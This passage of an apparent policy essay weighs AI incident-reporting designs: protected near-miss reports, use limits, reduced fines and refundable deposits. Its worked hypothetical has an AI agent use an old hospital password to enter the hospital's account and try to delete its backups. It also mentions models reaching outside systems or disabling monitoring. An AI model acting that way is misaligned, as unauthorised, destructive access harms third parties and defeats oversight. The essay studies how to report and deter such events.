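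Penalties for inaccurate reports can have a similar effect. A developer rarely understands an incident within 72 hours, so its lawyers may remove every detail that could turn out to be wrong. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes reduces this risk. A regulator could also promise not to penalize corrections made before anyone asks, while punishing omissions of facts that the developer's staff already knew. Under that rule, Cruise would have had no defense for failing to report that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

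A vague duty to report could also produce more reports than a regulator can read. A developer that faces a large penalty for omitting something, and none for reporting too much, will report every blocked connection and failed command, and it may be running thousands of agents. The regulator could then easily miss a serious incident, and a developer might even hide one among the trivial reports.

NHTSA's experience suggests starting with a broad reporting duty and narrowing it later. In 2025, the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some crashes with very minor damage. An AI regulator could require immediate reports when a model reaches an outside system or disables its monitoring, and a monthly summary of lesser events. It could apply the concealment penalty only when a developer knew the facts and a published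 list clearly required it to report them.

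## How could an AI regime combine protected reports with real sanctions?

An AI regime could protect developers that report near misses and still punish those that hide them, take reckless risks or fail to fix the problem. Researchers and policy groups have proposed most of the necessary parts: a body that receives reports but can't punish anyone, separate channels for severe harm and near misses, limits on how others may use a report, lower fines for developers that come forward, and a deposit that a developer loses if it acts in bad faith. Some of these parts can conflict. For example, if only the body that can't punish sees a report, the regulator can't lower a fine in return for it.

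### A recipient that can't punish anyone

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, probably at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sets technical standards and works with AI companies but does not regulate them, so it could receive reports from developers as NASA does from pilots. The hub would accept reports of dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. A company could reveal its identity only to the hub's staff. If it let the hub share a redacted version of its report with other contributors, it would get fuller access to theirs. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

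The proposal is weakest on what happens after a report arrives. The hub's staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and the FTC, but the proposal doesn't specify what steps would "minimize retribution" against companies that came forward. Croxton and colleagues also expect reporting to earn companies favor with enforcement agencies, which can happen only if those agencies learn who reported. After the FTC's document demands of October 2026, a developer's lawyers would probably want firmer protection, such as the regulation that keeps most ASRS reports out of FAA enforcement.

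In a 2026 law journal article, Michael Chatzipanagiotis applies aviation's approach to the EU AI Act. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), the article argues for separating reporting from liability and setting up independent authorities to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that airlines, aviation regulators and accident investigators belong to different institutions, and that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

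Separating reporting from liability would mainly encourage companies to report. An independent investigator would also be free to examine whether the regulator had contributed to an incident, for example by accepting a weak safety plan. At present, the authorities that receive reports under the AI Act can also impose fines. Under EU aviation law, reports also go to regulators, but the law restricts how regulators may use them. As a compromise, the EU could copy those restrictions for AI without creating a new agency, though it would probably have to amend the AI Act to make them binding.

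Removing names from reports protects pilots partly because there are so many of them. There are far fewer AI developers, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests described in a report may reveal which developer sent it. They would give the government the full report and remove names only from the versions sent to other developers and outside experts. Nobody seems to have a reliable way to hide the source of a detailed report in such a small industry, so the best response is to rely less on secrecy and more on limiting what people can do with the report.

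Keeping reports secret is useful even if the secrecy is imperfect. Suppose a near miss broke no rule, has a 10% chance of becoming public if the developer stays silent, and would cost the developer $20 million if it did. Staying silent then costs $2 million on average. The table shows how large a penalty for concealment would have to be for reporting to cost the same as silence, depending on how much a report raises the chance of exposure.

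| Chance of exposure after a report | Average cost of reporting | Concealment penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (perfect secrecy) | $2 million | None |
| 15% | $3 million | $10 million |
| 60% | $12 million | $100 million |
| 100% (public report) | $20 million | $180 million |

A collection of near misses would also interest attackers, because it would describe weaknesses that some developers had not yet fixed. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned about data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself. The hub would need strong security from the start and should collect only the technical details it needs.

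### Which events should developers have to report?

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems. They argue that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports, so a new system should start small and expand later, as the US drug regulator did with its Sentinel monitoring program.

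The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, similarly suggests making reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Depending on what counts as a threat, mandatory reporting might cover a test result showing that a model can help build a biological weapon.

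Others favor a much broader duty. Sidhu and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase, who would require reports of all incidents, including near misses. One argument for this is that some harms look trivial individually but are serious in total. But the broader duty would create more work for developers and the agency.

A purely voluntary channel for near misses would probably leave many unreported. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems can suffer from underreporting even when they protect reporters. Their proposal also concerns AI systems already in use, whereas the break-ins of 2026 mostly happened during tests. Denmark's rules for air traffic controllers made reports both compulsory and protected. An AI regime could do the same for a short list of near misses, such as any attempt by a model to enter an outside system without permission, and leave the rest voluntary.

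Legislators would have to write protection for reports into the law, because existing systems often reserve it for those who report voluntarily. In the comparison by Gailmard and colleagues, doctors who choose to report a drug's side effects are shielded from civil liability. The comparison lists no such shield for drug manufacturers, which must report and which frontier developers resemble more closely than they do doctors.

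Rivals would benefit from a developer's reports without bearing the burden of reporting. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports only with developers that contribute their own, and limiting what rivals receive. A report might describe a model's hazardous behavior but leave out its architecture, training methods and data. They admit that the line between safety information and commercial information isn't always clear, because a new alignment technique can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

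Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, even the most responsible company will take the blame for harm done by the least responsible. That gives the industry a reason to support reporting, but each company would still do best if its rivals reported and it didn't. It is better to require every developer to report the same events, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by being candid.

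### Protecting the report without hiding the facts

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest a safe harbor from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could mean only that nobody could sue a developer for filing a report, or it could also protect the developer from liability for the event it reported, which could leave victims without compensation. A limit on how reports can be used is a middle course, because victims could still sue over the event itself.

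Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a policy research group, warned in Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that reporting lowers the legal risk. In her view, a company that took part, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements has documents to show that it acted reasonably. This is convincing for a company that did make improvements, but if a company ignored a warning, the same documents would help the plaintiff.

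Jeanmarie's argument also conflicts with a strict use limit, which would stop a developer from citing its own report in its defense. The law could let the developer use the report if it gives the other side the whole file. Without that condition, developers could quote the flattering parts and keep the rest secret.

Victims need evidence to sue, and in AI cases most of it is often in the developer's records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and its root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident. A victim's lawyer would want much the same information, but a limit on how the report could be used would keep it out of court.

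The best way to combine protected reports with real sanctions is to separate the facts of an incident from the developer's analysis of its own mistakes. The developer would send the victim a notice stating when the model entered the victim's systems and what it did there, and the victim could use that notice in court. The analysis would go only to the reporting body. Logs would stay available to regulators and victims because they existed before the report.

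This works only if the developer keeps the logs. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and that period may end before anyone notices a gradual attack. Recent amendments also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules, until December 2027 at the earliest. A use limit should therefore come with a duty to preserve the relevant logs from the day of discovery until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. The victim would still have to pay an expert to interpret the logs, so this reply is only partly satisfactory.

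### Discounts and deposits

The idea of lower fines for prompt reports and verified repairs comes from work outside AI, such as Arlen and Kraakman's, and from the FAA's disclosure program for companies. Kolt and colleagues point to safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation as models. A discount suits severe harm better than near misses, because the regulator has to know about an event before it can reduce the fine. For a near miss, the neutral recipient could give the developer a dated receipt, as NASA does for pilots. The developer would show it to the regulator only if the regulator learned about the event from someone else.

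Kolt and colleagues also propose a kind of refundable bond. Each developer would pay a sum before joining a voluntary reporting system and get it back in installments as long as it took part in good faith. Because the developer would, in effect, pay the penalty for concealment in advance, the government wouldn't need a new power to fine, and nobody would have to collect money from a company that was fighting the penalty in court or had run out of cash.

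The proposal doesn't set the size of the deposit or a schedule for returning it, and both affect whether reporting is worthwhile for the developer. In the example where a report raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 15%, a $10 million deposit would be just enough. But if the developer got back $2 million after a year, the remaining $8 million would be too little. It would be better to hold the full sum until the developer leaves the system, and for a few years afterward in case a hidden incident comes to light. At 5% interest, tying up $10 million would cost the developer $500,000 a year, unless the holder of the deposit paid interest.

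Somebody also has to decide what counts as bad faith, and a developer would want whoever decides to gain nothing from keeping the money. If the deposit is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can refuse to pay it, much as most railroads declined to join C3RS. A law could require every frontier developer to pay.

### What each protection would cover

Neither Croxton and colleagues nor Kolt and colleagues say how long protection should last. The terms below are one possible combination that borrows from aviation and from the federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

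| Part of the regime | What it protects | From whom | For how long | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient for near misses | The developer's identity and the contents of the report | Regulator, plaintiffs and the public | Permanently, although other developers get an unnamed warning at once | Serious harm, a crime, or knowingly disabling a required safeguard |
| Mandatory report of severe harm to the regulator | Details that would help attackers | The public | Until the repair is complete | Nothing |
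| Use limit, for both channels | The report and any analysis written for it, but not logs or other existing records | Regulator and plaintiffs | Permanently | A knowingly false or incomplete report |
| Waived or reduced fine | The developer's money | Regulator only | Permanently, once an outside evaluator has verified the repair | Recklessness, a late report or a failed repair |
| Deposit | Nothing; the developer gets its money back | Not applicable | Until a few years after the developer leaves | Hiding an incident or deliberately misreporting one |

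The use limit has to be permanent because plaintiffs could otherwise wait for it to expire. The recipient also has to keep the developer's name for several years to recognize repeated failures, whereas NASA can return the pilot's details without keeping a copy. A court could order the recipient to hand over that name, so the law would have to prohibit such orders.

### A near miss from discovery to closure

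Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to clear old files from its own storage. The agent finds a password that a hospital, a former customer, once shared with the company. It logs in to the hospital's account, mistaking it for one of the company's own, and sends a command to delete the hospital's backups. The command fails because, a week earlier, the hospital had made its backups impossible to delete.

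The developer requires a person to approve any deletion outside the company, but the software that enforces this rule had mistaken the hospital's account for one of the developer's own. The developer had also promised in its published safety framework to erase former customers' passwords, but somebody had overlooked this one.

- **Day 1.** Monitoring software flags the failed command, and an engineer confirms what happened. The developer suspends the agent, copies the logs to storage that its models can't alter, and sends the hospital a factual notice.
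- **Day 3.** The developer sends a short report to the neutral recipient, marking which dates it knows and which it has estimated. It receives a dated receipt.
- **Day 10.** After interviewing the engineer, the recipient's analysts warn other developers that agents may use old customer passwords. They name neither the developer nor the hospital.
- **Day 30.** The developer submits a full analysis, including the agent's outputs and the reasons the approval software failed.
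- **Day 45.** An outside evaluator, whom the recipient chose, plants 50 dummy passwords in the developer's storage and runs the same kind of cleanup. Agents use two of them. The developer makes a further repair, and a second test finds no problem.
- **Day 75.** The recipient records the root cause and closes the case. It later publishes the lesson together with several similar cases, which makes the source harder to guess.

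Suppose the hospital complains in the fourth month to the regulator, which has heard nothing until then. The regulator can investigate using the hospital's records and the developer's logs, and it may well find that the developer broke its promise to erase old passwords. The developer then produces its receipt and the evaluator's result. The regulator waives the fine because the violation was inadvertent, the report was prompt and the repair worked, but it can still order further changes. The hospital can still sue for its costs, which are small in this case.

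The waiver binds only the regulator that offered it, so if the hospital were in another country, the developer might still face a fine there.

### Changing one fact at a time

When a developer reports a third event of the same kind, its protection should depend more on the cause than on the count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If the two earlier events had different causes and the developer fixed both, it should keep its full protection, because a developer that searches carefully will find more near misses than one that doesn't.

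If all three events had the same cause, the earlier repairs failed. The developer should lose the waiver, and the recipient should tell the regulator that a repair has failed repeatedly, without handing over the reports. The developer would have to keep the agent offline until it passed a broader test. As with late reports, the fine for a failed repair must still be lower than the average cost of hiding the event. The evaluator should decide whether the causes match, because the developer would benefit from describing an old fault as a new one.

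*A required safeguard had been switched off.* Suppose nobody approved the deletion because the approval step wasn't running. If an engineer had disabled the step by accident during an update, this would still be an honest mistake, and the developer would keep its protection. If a manager had knowingly disabled it to save time, the recipient would have to refer the case to the regulator, and the waiver would no longer apply. The use limit would remain, so the regulator would have to prove the case from the system's own record of who changed the setting. The engineer who reported the manager should keep full personal protection.

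Denying protection to reports of the cases that matter most gives developers a reason not to report them. Protecting those reports would be worse, since a company could then disable any safeguard and escape the penalty by reporting it. The best remedy is to make discovery likely without a report, for instance by automatically notifying auditors whenever somebody disables a required safeguard.

*The report omitted a victim.* Suppose the agent had also entered a clinic's account and deleted a week of appointments. If patients missed urgent treatment, this harm might be severe enough that the developer must report it to the regulator. If the developer hadn't found the second intrusion by day 3, it should be able to correct its report and tell the clinic without losing protection. If its staff knew and left the clinic out, the developer should lose the waiver, the use limit and its deposit, and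 pay a concealment penalty. The time limit for the clinic to sue should start only when the clinic learns what happened.

The hardest case is a developer that would have found the clinic if it had searched properly. Kolt and colleagues favor legal sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. Such sanctions would encourage thorough searches, but they might also lead lawyers to delay a report until they were sure of every detail. A reasonable compromise is to forgive gaps in the initial report and hold the developer to a higher standard in the full analysis on day 30.

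### Harm too large for any fine

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it cares only about its own costs, it won't spend $5 billion on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Raising the fine for the catastrophe makes no difference, because the company couldn't pay even the existing one, and a deposit can't exceed what the company owns either.

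The best response is to penalize the missing safeguard before anything goes wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety practices throughout development, not only at release, and disclose them to an independent auditor. If the auditor had a 50% chance of noticing the missing safeguard, a $10 billion fine would add $5 billion to the developer's expected loss and make the safeguard worth buying. No current AI law allows a fine close to that size for most developers. The power to block a release until the safeguard is in place would work without such a fine, provided the regulator knew which safeguard to demand.

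Aviation has learned a great deal from its crashes, but after a large enough AI catastrophe there might be nobody able to apply the lessons. Near misses and dangerous findings allow some learning beforehand, which is a good reason to protect those who report them. But they help only if the catastrophe resembles earlier, smaller failures. If a model with a new capability did enormous damage the first time it failed, there would have been no earlier incident to report, and a reporting system could not have prevented the damage. Prevention would depend on testing the model before release and on someone being willing to stop the release when the results were unclear.
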